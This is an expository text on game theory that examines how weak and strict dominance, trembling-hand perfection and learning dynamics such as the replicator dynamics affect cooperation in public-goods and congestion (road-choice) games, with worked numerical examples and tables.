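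Suppose each person who means to withhold contributes by mistake with probability ε. If nobody else intends to contribute, a person who contributes gains 2ε² on average. This gain is very small but positive, so withholding is no longer a best reply. The equilibrium with one contributor fails for the same reason. Only full contribution is trembling-hand perfect, and it gives each person 2 instead of 0.

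The potential shows why the two games have different results. In the refund game, it is 0 with zero, one or two contributors and −2 with three, so mistakes that add contributors bring the others closer to the point where contributing benefits them. In the two-road game, it is flat at first but then rises as more drivers take the slow road, so mistakes that put extra drivers there give the rest a reason to avoid it.

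The next table applies the same test to all four versions of the threshold game from the dominance tests.

| Contributions needed | Refund on failure | Contributors in pure equilibria | Those that survive trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| 3 | no | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 |
| 2 | yes | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 0, 1 or 3 | 3 |

Without a refund, all the pure equilibria are strict, so testing them against small mistakes rules none of them out. A refund creates ties between contributing and not contributing when the project fails, and small mistakes can break these ties. If the project has a refund and needs two contributions, small mistakes rule out the equilibrium in which nobody contributes, even though contributing is not a dominant strategy.

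The argument needs care when people can choose how much to give. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study a group collecting money for a streetlight. Each person offers any amount, the group builds the light if the offers cover its cost, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. In one example the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Any pair of offers that adds up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, is an equilibrium. So is any pair in which both offers are at most 0.4, because either person would have to pay at least 0.6 to get the light built, which would leave them no better off.

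Trembles alone do not rule out the equilibrium in which both offer nothing. Suppose people who err nearly always offer the full 1. A person who expects this should offer nothing, since the other will either give nothing or pay for the whole light. Bagnoli and Lipman regard such mistakes as implausible, because offering 1 for something worth 0.6 is a dominated strategy. They therefore delete dominated strategies first and apply the trembles to the remaining game. Once neither person can offer more than 0.6, an offer below 0.4 can never get the light built, and a larger offer weakly dominates it.

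The outcomes of the streetlight game that survive this two-step test are exactly its core, the outcomes that no group could improve on by acting on its own. The light gets built if it is worth more in total than it costs. The three-person refund game does not need the extra step, because nobody can offer more than 3 for a good worth 5. Bagnoli and Lipman assume throughout that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. People who are unsure of these values may offer too little in the hope of getting the light for less.

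### Whether to discard weakly dominated strategies

The main argument for discarding such strategies is that a player loses nothing by being cautious. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) starts from the standard result that a strategy is admissible, meaning not weakly dominated, exactly when it is a best reply to some belief that gives positive probability to everything the others could do. A driver can thus justify taking the slow road only if certain that nobody else will take it, because any doubt makes the fast road the better choice. Since the fast road is never slower, there seems to be no reason to rely on that certainty.

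If the tenth driver takes the fast road as a precaution, it may be worth half a second to that driver, while each of the other nine loses a whole unit. The argument still holds because the drivers are assumed to care only about their own travel times, but even a very slight concern for others could reverse the choice.

A more technical objection is that the result can depend on the order of deletion under weak dominance, though it never does under strict dominance. Suppose the analyst deletes Ann's slow road first. With Ann certain to take the fast road, Ben's cost is 2 on either road, so neither of his choices is dominated. The remaining outcomes have social costs of 4 and 3. If the analyst starts with Ben instead, Ann keeps both roads. Deleting the slow road for both at once leaves only the outcome with a social cost of 4. With ten drivers, deleting one driver's slow road at a time always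 leaves the last driver with both roads, so the outcome with a social cost of 91 survives.

Deleting for both drivers at once treats them alike, but it also removes the reason for each deletion. Ann gives up the slow road because Ben might take it, and Ben gives it up because Ann might, but after the deletion neither can take it. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, takes this as a sign that repeated deletion needs a better foundation, and looks for one in common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Samuelson assumes it is common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies and works out what they could then do. Each player's set of possible choices must contain exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated given the other player's set.

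For Ann and Ben, this condition has two solutions. In one, Ben takes the fast road and Ann may take either. In the other, Ann takes the fast road and Ben may take either. Confining both to the fast road is not a solution, because if Ann knew that Ben would take the fast road, the slow road would no longer be dominated for her. Samuelson shows that in some games common knowledge allows several solutions, and that it need not confine players to their dominant strategies even when everyone has one. If Ann and Ben made only the choices allowed by both solutions, they would both take the fast road, but Samuelson points out that in other games the solutions have no choices in common.

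Some games have no solution, meaning that no pair of choice sets is consistent with common knowledge of caution. A game between a householder and a burglar has the same structure as one of Samuelson's examples. The householder can lock her door at no cost, and locking matters only if the burglar tries it. The burglar wants to try the door if it is unlocked and stay at home if it is locked. Leaving the door unlocked is weakly dominated, so a cautious householder locks it, and a burglar who knows this stays at home. But if the householder knows that he will stay at home, locking makes no difference, and she may leave the door unlocked. The burglar might then try it, which gives her a reason to lock it again.

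Weak dominance can also depend on how the analyst describes the game. Kohlberg and Mertens considered deleting dominated strategies before applying a further test. They rejected this procedure because, as Samuelson explains, dominance may disappear when an entry in the table is replaced with a small contest that is worth the same to the players on average. Suppose that whenever Ann is on the slow road and Ben is on the fast one, they also play a guessing game for one unit of time, which Ann wins if both have named the same side of a coin. The guessing game is worth nothing to either if both play well. But if Ben has chosen "fast road and heads", Ann loses only 1 unit of time with "slow road and heads", against 2 on the fast road, so "slow road and heads" is no longer dominated. Trembles are more robust here. If both guess at random, Ann still loses 2 units on average on the slow road, while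 any chance that Ben takes the slow road by mistake brings her average loss on the fast road below 2.

To reconcile caution with knowledge, Brandenburger and colleagues let a player regard some of the others' choices as infinitely less likely than the rest without ruling them out. The householder's main hypothesis is that the burglar will stay at home, which leaves her indifferent about locking the door. Her secondary hypothesis, that he will come, breaks the tie, so she locks it. In the same way, Ann can be as good as sure that Ben will take the fast road and still choose it herself, because the fast road would be better for her if he did not. In the two-road game, this leaves only the outcome in which both take the fast road.

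In some games, Brandenburger and colleagues' solution allows several sets of strategies, including some that repeated deletion would remove. To justify a given number of rounds of deletion, they have to allow for players with every possible cautious belief and for some who are not cautious at all. They prove that, under certain further conditions, players with such a wide range of possible beliefs cannot have the required confidence in one another at every level at once.

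These difficulties arise from repeated deletion, but the two-road game requires only one round. If each driver sees even a small chance that someone else will take the slow road, all of them choose the fast one, whatever they believe about one another's caution. If an analyst thinks nine of the drivers are certain to take the fast road, this argument doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which the tenth takes the slow one.

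## Testing whether cooperation survives gradual learning

The tests so far assume that each player works out the best choice, perhaps allowing for other people's mistakes. Commuters and farmers are more likely to try something, see how it goes and adjust. A learning model describes how these adjustments change the share of people who cooperate. It can show whether cooperation disappears and, unlike the dominance and tremble tests, how long that takes.

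The standard model is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 as a description of natural selection. A strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If xᵢ is the share of people using strategy i, uᵢ is its payoff and ū is the average payoff, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

*Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists three kinds of imitation that lead to this equation. In one, people occasionally meet someone at random and, if that person is earning more, copy them with a probability proportional to the difference. The equation can also describe one player learning alone, in which case xᵢ is the probability that the player chooses i. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) derives it for a player who keeps a running total of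 what each strategy would have earned and chooses each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. Time t is measured in periods whose length depends on how often people reconsider.

### Why strictly dominated strategies die out

Suppose strategy j strictly dominates strategy i, and some people use each at the start. The proof follows the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares. Its rate of change is the difference between the two growth rates, so the average payoff cancels:

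d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (uᵢ − ū) − (uⱼ − ū) = uᵢ − uⱼ.

In a finite game, the advantage of j over i has a smallest value ε, which is positive because the dominance is strict. The logarithm therefore falls by at least ε in every period, and

xᵢ(t)/xⱼ(t) ≤ [xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0)]·e^(−εt).

Since xⱼ can never exceed 1, xᵢ must go to zero, and it does so exponentially.

In the irrigation game, a farmer always earns 2 dollars more by not contributing. If a large population of farmers meets in random groups of four, the ratio of contributors to non-contributors shrinks by a factor of e² in every period. If half the farmers contribute at the start, only 1 per cent still do after 2.3 periods.

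The proof assumes nothing about how the other players behave, so the dominated strategy declines relative to the one that dominates it even if the other players follow a different rule or never stop changing their strategies. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits Ethan Akin with proving the result for the replicator dynamics in 1980. John Nachbar extended it in 1990 to all rules under which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates, and Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang extended it in 1992 to mixed strategies under a narrower class of rules.

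A strategy dominated only by a mixture of other strategies is harder to eliminate. It can survive if people revise their choices in separate rounds instead of continuously. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) identified an extra condition that is sufficient, and essentially necessary, for eliminating it in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*. This problem does not arise in games with only two choices, such as the irrigation and two-road games.

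### Weak dominance in a single population

In the continuum version of the two-road game, let s be the share of drivers on the slow road. The fast road then costs 1 − s, which is s less than the slow one. A driver on the slow road meets someone from the fast road with probability 1 − s and copies them at a rate s, so

ds/dt = −s·(1 − s)·s = −s²(1 − s).

The same equation describes Ann and Ben's game if a large population of drivers meets in random pairs.

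Cooperation still dies out, but much more slowly. The advantage of the fast road no longer has a positive minimum, because it equals s and shrinks along with the number of cooperators. Once s is small, the equation is close to ds/dt = −s², whose solution behaves like 1/t. The exact time needed to fall from s₀ to s is

[1/s + ln((1 − s)/s)] − [1/s₀ + ln((1 − s₀)/s₀)].

For a fall from 0.5 to 0.01, this gives 104.6 − 2 = 102.6 periods. If the slow road costs 1.1 instead, the fast road's advantage is s + 0.1, which makes the dominance strict. The table compares the two cases.

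| Share on the slow road falls from 0.5 to | Periods if the slow road costs 1 | Periods if it costs 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 1,005 | 47 |

At first, learning under strict dominance is hard to distinguish from learning under weak dominance. Later, each tenfold reduction in the share of drivers on the slow road takes about 23 periods under strict dominance, but under weak dominance it takes about ten times as long as the one before. If the slow road costs 0.9, neither road dominates, and the share on the slow road settles at 0.1. An analyst therefore could not tell from early observations which of the three games the drivers are playing.

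### Two drivers who learn separately

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben face each other every day, and each learns from their own experience. Let p be the probability that Ann takes the slow road and q the probability that Ben does. The fast road saves Ann q on average and saves Ben p, so

dp/dt = −p(1 − p)q and dq/dt = −q(1 − q)p.

(p and q can also stand for shares in two separate populations, such as commuters from two suburbs.) Both probabilities fall, but they need not both reach zero. The equations imply that ln(1 − p) and ln(1 − q) each rise at the rate pq, so their difference stays constant, and so does the ratio (1 − p)/(1 − q).

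If Ann starts at 0.8 and Ben at 0.5, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Learning stops when Ben's probability reaches zero. At that point 1 − p is 0.4, so Ann still takes the slow road with probability 0.6. The expected social cost is 3.4, compared with 4 when both always take the fast road.

Because Ann uses the slow road more than Ben does, Ben has the stronger reason to leave it, and his probability of using it, q, falls to 0.01 in about 7 periods. Ann's probability, p, falls more slowly. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) falls at the rate q, and q totals only 0.98 over all time, so p falls from 0.8 to a limit of 0.6.

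If Ann's starting probability of cooperating, p₀, is higher than Ben's, q₀, her final probability is (p₀ − q₀)/(1 − q₀). Cooperation disappears only if both start with the same probability, in which case they follow the same path as the single population. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the final probability of the player who starts higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Averaged over these draws, the expected social cost at the end is 3.5.

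When ten drivers learn separately, only the one who starts out most likely to take the slow road can keep using it. That driver meets fewer others there than anyone else does, and so has the weakest reason to leave. Drivers in a single population cannot diverge in this way because they all copy from the same pool.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove more generally that either a weakly dominated strategy dies out, or every combination of the others' choices against which it does worse dies out, or both. So either Ann or Ben eventually gives up the slow road. In the single population, these two outcomes are the same, because the drivers who make the slow road a bad choice are the ones using it.

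A weakly dominated strategy can survive in a single population if it does worse only against some third strategy. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) gives an example in which strategy A earns more than strategy B only against people who use strategy C, and C is strictly dominated. People in the model copy anyone they see earning more, however small the difference. C dies out, and A and B then coexist. The replicator dynamics has the same result, because C disappears exponentially and so gives A only a limited total advantage over B.

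After a small disturbance to any equilibrium of Ann and Ben's game, play stays nearby but generally settles at a slightly different equilibrium. So none of the equilibria, including the one with both drivers on the fast road, is asymptotically stable, which would require play to return to the original equilibrium. In the single population, by contrast, the outcome with everyone on the fast road is asymptotically stable, because any small group that moves to the slow road eventually drifts back.

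In the refund game that needs all three contributions, learning leads everyone to contribute from any start at which all three people have a positive probability of contributing. If they contribute with probabilities a, b and c, the first gains 2bc on average by contributing, so the logarithm of a/(1 − a) rises at the rate 2bc. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so all three probabilities rise and this rate never falls. In the road game, by contrast, learning weakens the reason to change.

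However, contributions can grow very slowly at first. In a single population with a share c of contributors, dc/dt = 2c³(1 − c). The share takes 29 periods to rise from 10 to 50 per cent, but about 2,550 to reach 50 per cent from 1 per cent. An organiser who waited 100 periods might conclude that the refund had failed.

### Drift when people sometimes switch at random

People also change roads for reasons that have nothing to do with travel time. Suppose random switching pulls each driver's probability towards one half at a small rate m:

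dp/dt = −p(1 − p)q + m(½ − p),

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)p + m(½ − q).

Without the extra terms, play stops at a point such as p = 0.6, q = 0. With them, Ben keeps trying the slow road occasionally. His probability settles where the random inflow of about m/2 balances the loss of about pq from learning, so q ≈ m/(2p). Putting this into Ann's equation gives

dp/dt ≈ −m(1 − p)/2 + m(½ − p) = −mp/2.

Ann's probability therefore shrinks by a fraction of about m/2 per period. If m is 0.001, it halves roughly every 1,400 periods, whereas play took only about 7 periods to come close to p = 0.6. This slow movement along a connected set of equilibria is called drift. It continues until each driver takes the slow road with probability of about √(m/2), or 0.022. A smaller m brings the final outcome closer to both drivers always taking the fast road, but play takes longer to get there.

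Drift does not always favour the outcome without cooperation. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies drift in the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Refusing a positive offer is weakly dominated, so the standard prediction is that proposers offer as little as possible and responders accept. But if proposers have learned not to make low offers, a responder who would refuse them loses almost nothing.

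In their simulations, the players divided 40 units, and some people in each role learned a strategy suited to a different game. When 1 per cent of proposers and 0.01 per cent of responders did so, offers fell to the minimum of 1 unit. When these error rates were reversed, proposers offered 9 units. Reducing both rates together did not remove the difference, because the direction of the drift depends on their ratio. Offers quickly reached 7 to 9 units whatever the error rates, and in some cases fell to 1 only much later.

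Gale and colleagues also solved a version with one high and one low offer. When random errors divide evenly between the two choices, high offers backed by the threat of refusal can persist only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as error-prone as proposers.

The two-road game is even more sensitive. Suppose random switching affects Ann at the rate a and Ben at the rate b. The same steps now give

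dp/dt ≈ −b(1 − p)/2 + a(½ − p),

which is zero at p = (a − b)/(2a − b). If Ann switches at random twice as often as Ben, she ends up taking the slow road one third of the time. This remains true however rare the random switches are, as long as the ratio stays the same. Any difference between the two rates leaves some cooperation in place.

The trembling-hand test rules out all these outcomes, even if Ann would save very little by taking the fast road. But a gradual learner hardly reacts to a very small saving, so random switching can outweigh it.

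There is also reason to expect unequal error rates. Gale and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention when less is at stake, and model the error rate as βα/(α + λ), where α and β are constants and λ is the difference in expected payoff between a player's best and worst choices. When Ben nearly always takes the fast road, Ann has almost nothing at stake, while Ben would lose p by joining her on the slow road, so Ann is more careless. With this formula and a very small β, her probability settles at (1 − α)/2 if α is below 1, which is 0.45 for α = 0.1. If α is 1 or more, attention depends too little on the stakes to stop the drift, and cooperation gradually disappears.

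*Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1999) concludes that when equilibria form connected sets, a model has to include drift explicitly, because the stability of a set can depend on it. For the road game, this means finding out why each driver occasionally changes roads, and how often.

### How the learning rule changes the result

Even without random switching, what happens to a weakly dominated strategy depends on how people respond to small differences. The table shows the results of five learning rules for Ann and Ben, starting from p = 0.8 and q = 0.5.

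| Learning rule | Change in Ann's probability | What stays constant | Final p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | dp/dt = −p(1 − p)q | (1 − p)/(1 − q) | 0.6 and 0 |
| Smith | dp/dt = −pq | p − q | 0.3 and 0 |
| Projection | dp/dt = −q/2 | p² − q² | 0.62 and 0 |
| Best response | dp/dt = −p | p/q | 0 and 0 |
| Second-order replicator | d²/dt² ln(p/(1 − p)) = −q | – | 0 and 0 |

Under the Smith rule, drivers consider a road at random, instead of copying a person, and switch at a rate proportional to the saving. The projection rule uses the same running totals as the replicator dynamics, but probabilities change linearly with the totals and can reach zero, so Ben stops using the slow road after about 1.5 periods. Under the first three rules, Ann responds in proportion to q, so she stops changing when Ben leaves the slow road. Some cooperation therefore survives, and the amount depends on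 the rule.

Under the best-response rule, everyone who reconsiders takes the faster road, however little it saves. Ann's probability of taking the slow road therefore falls as fast as the rule allows as long as q is positive, and it drops below 0.01 in 4.4 periods. The trembling-hand test gives the same answer because it also assumes that people act on arbitrarily small differences.

The last rule, from *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012), reaches that outcome through memory. Players keep a running total of each strategy's payoffs, then add up those totals over time. The fast road's accumulated lead therefore keeps moving Ann towards it after Ben has stopped using the slow road. Laraki and Mertikopoulos prove that all weakly dominated strategies die out under such rules, whatever the other players do, provided players start without a strong bias towards any strategy.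 The proof does not cover strategies that become weakly dominated only after others are removed.

This rule gives more weight to old experiences than to recent ones. Laraki and Mertikopoulos acknowledge that this may seem counter-intuitive, since models of learning usually discount the past. Results under this rule are therefore weak evidence that real drivers would abandon the slow road.

Some learning rules also preserve strictly dominated strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) proves that every rule meeting four conditions does so in some games. The conditions are that behaviour changes smoothly with payoffs and shares, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow, play comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and a best choice that nobody is using starts to attract users. The Smith rule meets all four. The replicator dynamics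 fails the last two, because people cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses.

One of their examples modifies rock-paper-scissors so that a win earns 1, a loss earns −2 and a tie earns 0. They add a copy of scissors that always earns slightly less than the original. Players keep cycling through the strategies, and each time scissors does well, the copy does nearly as well, so some players who were doing badly switch to it. In their simulations of the Smith rule, at least 10 per cent of players regularly used the copy even when it earned 0.31 less than the original.

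This can happen only if play never settles, because under these rules any resting point is a Nash equilibrium and so contains no strictly dominated strategy. In a congestion game with a continuum of drivers, the second condition ensures that the potential falls whenever the shares change, so play cannot cycle and the exception does not apply to roads. It also does not apply to the irrigation game with a single population, because a single share that changes smoothly cannot cycle.

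Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that imitation can preserve a strictly dominated strategy even with only two choices. Under the replicator dynamics, people consider each strategy exactly as often as they meet someone using it. If a farmer instead looks at three others, notes which choices occur among them and picks one at random to consider, a rare choice gets up to 1.5 times as much consideration as its share would give it. If the farmer adopts contributing with probability 0.50 when considering it, and not contributing, which earns more, with probability 0.55, contributors settle at about 40 per cent of the population. They disappear only if the probability of adopting not contributing is at least 1.5 times that of adopting contributing.

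That outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because any contributor would earn 2 dollars more by stopping. Farmers keep switching in both directions, and the outcome lasts because they judge the choice they are considering without comparing it with their current one. If people switch only to a choice that currently earns more on average, contributing dies out in this game. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that strictly dominated strategies can survive under some rules that do compare payoffs, but their proof for these rules requires games in which play keeps cycling.

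Comparing payoffs is not enough to eliminate cooperation if the payoffs were earned in different circumstances. In slides for a talk, Lahkar describes a rule under which people choose according to their average payoffs in a few trials, and lists applications to public goods and the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each farmer who reconsiders tries contributing in one random group and not contributing in another, then adopts whichever earned more. Contributing costs the farmer a net 2 dollars, but each extra contributor among the neighbours is worth 8 dollars to the farmer. Contributing therefore looks better whenever the group in which the farmer tried it had more other contributors than the second group.

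When a small share s of farmers contributes, this happens with probability about 3s, so contributing spreads from a small start. The share settles at about 33 per cent, although contributing is strictly dominated. As the number of trials increases, lucky and unlucky groups average out and the rule approaches best response, under which nobody contributes.

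## Inefficient equilibria that learning moves away from

In the two-road game, the cooperative choice is weakly dominated, and learning removes most or all of the cooperation. In some other congestion games, the wasteful choice is weakly dominated instead. Everyone making that choice can still be an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets the same payoff, but people who learn from experience move away from it.

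### When the wasteful choice is dominated

George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias published the standard example in 2005 to show how inefficient an equilibrium can be when costs rise in proportion to load. Piliouras and colleagues analyze learning in this game. Three players share six roads, and the cost of each road is the number of players using it. Each player can take an efficient route of two roads or a wasteful route of three.

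| Player | Efficient route | Wasteful route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁, v₁ | u₂, v₂, v₃ |
| 2 | u₂, v₂ | u₃, v₃, v₁ |
| 3 | u₃, v₃ | u₁, v₁, v₂ |

If all three players take their efficient routes, every road has one user and each player's total delay is 2. If all three take their wasteful routes, each u road has one user and each v road has two, so each player's total delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The second outcome is also an equilibrium. If player 1 alone switched to the efficient route, u₁ would have two users and v₁ would have three, so player 1's total delay would still be 5.

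Let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that players 2 and 3 take their efficient routes. Adding up the expected loads, player 1's expected cost is 5 + q₂ on the wasteful route and 5 − q₂ − 2q₃ on the efficient one. The wasteful route therefore costs 2(q₂ + q₃) more, so it is never better, and it is equally good only if players 2 and 3 are both certain to take their wasteful routes.

The other two players face the same difference, so the private gain from not cooperating is d(k) = −2k, where k is the number of others on efficient routes. In the two-road game it was d(k) = k. With the sign reversed, the only equilibria are everyone on the wasteful routes and everyone on the efficient routes. If any player has a positive probability of taking the efficient route, the other two strictly prefer their efficient routes, which makes the first player strictly prefer the efficient route too.

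| Players on efficient routes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal's potential | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Social cost | 15 | 16 | 13 | 6 |

The first player to switch raises the social cost. If player 1 switches first, player 1's own cost stays the same, but the cost of player 3, who uses both u₁ and v₁, rises by 1. As with a threshold good, cooperation brings a benefit only when enough players cooperate.

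Piliouras and colleagues describe the wasteful route as "almost everywhere strictly dominated". If we draw q₂ and q₃ as the two sides of a square, the wasteful route is strictly worse at every point except one corner, which has no area. In a finite game, this condition is equivalent to weak dominance, because a tie is possible only if the others rule out at least one of their choices. The slow road in the two-road game, which is the cooperative choice, is also almost everywhere strictly dominated.

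Under the replicator dynamics, player 1's probability of taking the efficient route changes at the rate

dq₁/dt = 2q₁(1 − q₁)(q₂ + q₃),

and the same holds for the others with the labels exchanged. If all three probabilities start above zero, all three rise until everyone takes the efficient route. For three drivers in the two-road game, the equations are the same except that −1 replaces the 2. Play in the three-player game therefore follows the same curves as in the road game, in the opposite direction and twice as fast.

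The potential explains why play can't return to the wasteful equilibrium. Its expected value is 12 − 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃), which is highest when at most one player has any chance of taking the efficient route. If all three probabilities start above zero, the potential starts below 12 and learning lowers it further. Piliouras and colleagues' proof covers every continuous learning rule under which the potential keeps falling outside equilibrium. In the two-road game, the potential is at its minimum when everyone takes the fast road, so by the same argument learning moves play towards that outcome.

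Leaving the bad equilibrium can take a long time. In a single population that meets in random groups of three, the share on efficient routes takes about 26 periods to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, and about 250 if it starts at 0.1 per cent. Learning is slow at first because the advantage of the efficient route is four times that share, which is very small at the start.

The result also depends on the tie. If each wasteful route cost 0.1 less, all players taking these routes would be a strict equilibrium at a cost of 4.9 each, and a single population would stay there if fewer than 2.5 per cent started on efficient routes. Piliouras and colleagues regard the set of starting points that lead to such an equilibrium as negligible, and it is small if all starting points are equally likely. But people who have used the wasteful routes for years, and have only just gained access to better ones, would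 start inside it.

### Why mixed equilibria are usually saddle points

Learning also moves away from most equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose Ann and Ben choose between two identical roads, and the trip on each road takes as many minutes as the road has users. If both toss a coin, each road takes 1.5 minutes on average, so neither gains by changing. Each would take only 1 minute if they used different roads.

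Let q and r be the probabilities that Ann and Ben take the first road. The expected potential is 3 − q − r + 2qr, which equals 2.5 when both toss a coin. It rises to 2.5 + 2h² if both raise their probabilities by h, and falls to 2.5 − 2h² if Ann raises hers by h and Ben lowers his by h. The coin-toss equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another. If Ann starts out slightly more likely than Ben to take the first road, learning widens the difference until each has a road alone.

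Piliouras and colleagues prove that this is the normal case in every game with an exact potential. A player who randomises is indifferent between the choices in use, so the potential has zero slope at the equilibrium. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player's probabilities change. Every diagonal entry in its matrix of second derivatives is therefore zero. The curvatures along the matrix's principal directions have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they sum to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative.

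The theorem does not apply to the mixed equilibria of the two-road game, which fall under this exception. Only one driver randomises in them, and changing that driver's probability leaves the potential unchanged, so all its curvatures within the choices in use are zero. This fits the earlier finding that learning can stop at such an equilibrium.

The same reasoning about the diagonal applies at a corner where every player is indifferent. At the wasteful equilibrium of the three-player game, the curvature is −4 in the direction where all three probabilities rise together and +2 in the directions at right angles to it. When three drivers all take the fast road, the curvatures are +2 and −1. Both equilibria are therefore saddle points if we extend the potential beyond the range of real probabilities. But the potential of the road game falls only in directions that would make some driver's probability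 negative. An analyst therefore can't tell whether learning will leave a corner just from knowing that it is a saddle point, because that also depends on which directions keep the probabilities valid.

A four-player network that Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein published in 2005 has a bad equilibrium with open directions of both kinds. Player 1's wasteful route costs 2q₂ − q₃ + 2q₄ more than the efficient one, so the wasteful route costs less when only player 3 has switched, and neither route dominates. In Piliouras and colleagues' simulations, some paths slow down near the bad equilibrium before turning towards the efficient one, so a short run could be mistaken for convergence.

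The definition of equilibrium doesn't capture these differences because, if every player is indifferent between all their strategies, the outcome remains an equilibrium when we reverse some or all of the players' aims. Ann and Ben could both toss coins in equilibrium whether they want to avoid each other, they want to meet, or Ann wants to meet Ben and he wants to avoid her. Piliouras and colleagues prove that, for typical games with N players and m strategies each, where m is at least three, an equilibrium that uses every strategy is shared by at least 2^(Nm) games with different incentives.

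### Overshooting on two identical roads

So far the learners have adjusted in very small steps. With larger steps, play can fail to settle even when the only equilibrium is also the best outcome. Suppose a continuum of drivers chooses between two identical roads, each with cost x^p when a share x of the drivers uses it. Neither road dominates, because the better road is the one with fewer users. The only equilibrium is an even split, which also minimises the social cost.

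Suppose drivers revise their choices once a day by multiplicative weights update, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator dynamics. If a share x takes the first road today, the odds x/(1 − x) are multiplied overnight by

exp(−a[x^p − (1 − x)^p]).

The term in brackets is the extra cost of the first road, and the step parameter a measures how strongly drivers react to it. Near the even split, a deviation of h from one half becomes h(1 − ap/2^p) the next day. The deviation shrinks if 1 − ap/2^p is between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2^(p+1)/p. Above that value, so many drivers leave the busier road that the other road becomes even busier than the one they left had been.

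When p = 1, the limit on a is 4. At a = 4, a split of 60 to 40 becomes roughly 40 to 60 the next day, so a third of the drivers on the busier road must switch. Piliouras and colleagues prove that when a exceeds the limit, the first road's share of drivers ends up alternating between σ and 1 − σ from almost every starting point. As a grows, σ approaches zero, so on any given day nearly everyone uses the same road. Their delay is almost 1 instead of (1/2)^p, so the average delay approaches 2^p times the optimum.

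The next table gives these limits, the step parameter, and the cost when the share of drivers taking the first road alternates daily between 10 and 90 per cent.

| p | Even split loses stability above a = | Alternation of 10 and 90 per cent occurs at a = | Its cost relative to the optimum | Limit for very large a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8 |
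| 4 | 8 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 16 |

In the last row, the alternation occurs below the value at which the even split loses stability. With p = 4 and a = 6.7, small disturbances to the even split die out, but a large one, such as closing a road for a day, can start an alternation that continues indefinitely.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, had already studied two roads whose travel times rise in proportion to use. If the roads differ, so that the equilibrium split is uneven, a large enough step parameter produces chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. The dynamics then have cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again.

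Even then, the average share on each road over many days converges exactly to the equilibrium share b. Each day the log-odds change in proportion to b − x. The sum of these changes stays bounded because the shares never come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the average of b − x over a long period must go to zero. An analyst with only monthly averages of traffic would think the roads were in equilibrium. The average travel time would still be too high, because the crowded days add more to it than the quiet days take away.

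### Why a dominated road cannot cause overshooting

Drivers can overshoot only if the slow road sometimes becomes the quicker one. In the continuum version of the two-road game, the fast road's advantage is s, the share of drivers on the slow road, which is never negative. Under the same daily update, the odds of taking the slow road are multiplied by exp(−as). This factor is below 1 whenever anyone uses the slow road, so s falls every day, however large a is. It also falls under any other rule that moves people only towards the quicker road.

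Even with large steps, the last drivers leave the slow road slowly, as found earlier. If half the drivers start on the slow road and a is 10, only 0.7 per cent are left there after one day. But the fast road is then only slightly faster, so the share takes about another 85 days to fall to 0.1 per cent.

Overshooting returns if the slow road is made slightly faster. If its travel time is 1 − b, the share of drivers on it at equilibrium is b. Under the rule that Chotibut and colleagues analyse, the odds of taking it are multiplied by exp(−a(s − b)), where s is the current share on it. The equilibrium is stable as long as a is below 2/[b(1 − b)]. That limit is 8 for b = 0.5, about 22 for b = 0.1 and about 202 for b = 0.01, and it grows without bound as b approaches zero. In games close to the two-road game, drivers would therefore have to react extremely strongly before the traffic became unstable.

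Learning can be unstable even when one road has a fixed cost. Piliouras and colleagues give an example in which one road always costs 2/3, while the cost of the other rises gently until 70 per cent of drivers use it and steeply after that. The drivers adjust by gradient descent, which changes the share on each road in proportion to the cost difference. The share on the second road then cycles through 10, 70 and 90 per cent, and a cycle of length three implies Li–Yorke chaos. The second road costs less than the first on the first two days of the cycle and more on the third, so again neither road dominates.

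### No-regret learners can play dominated strategies

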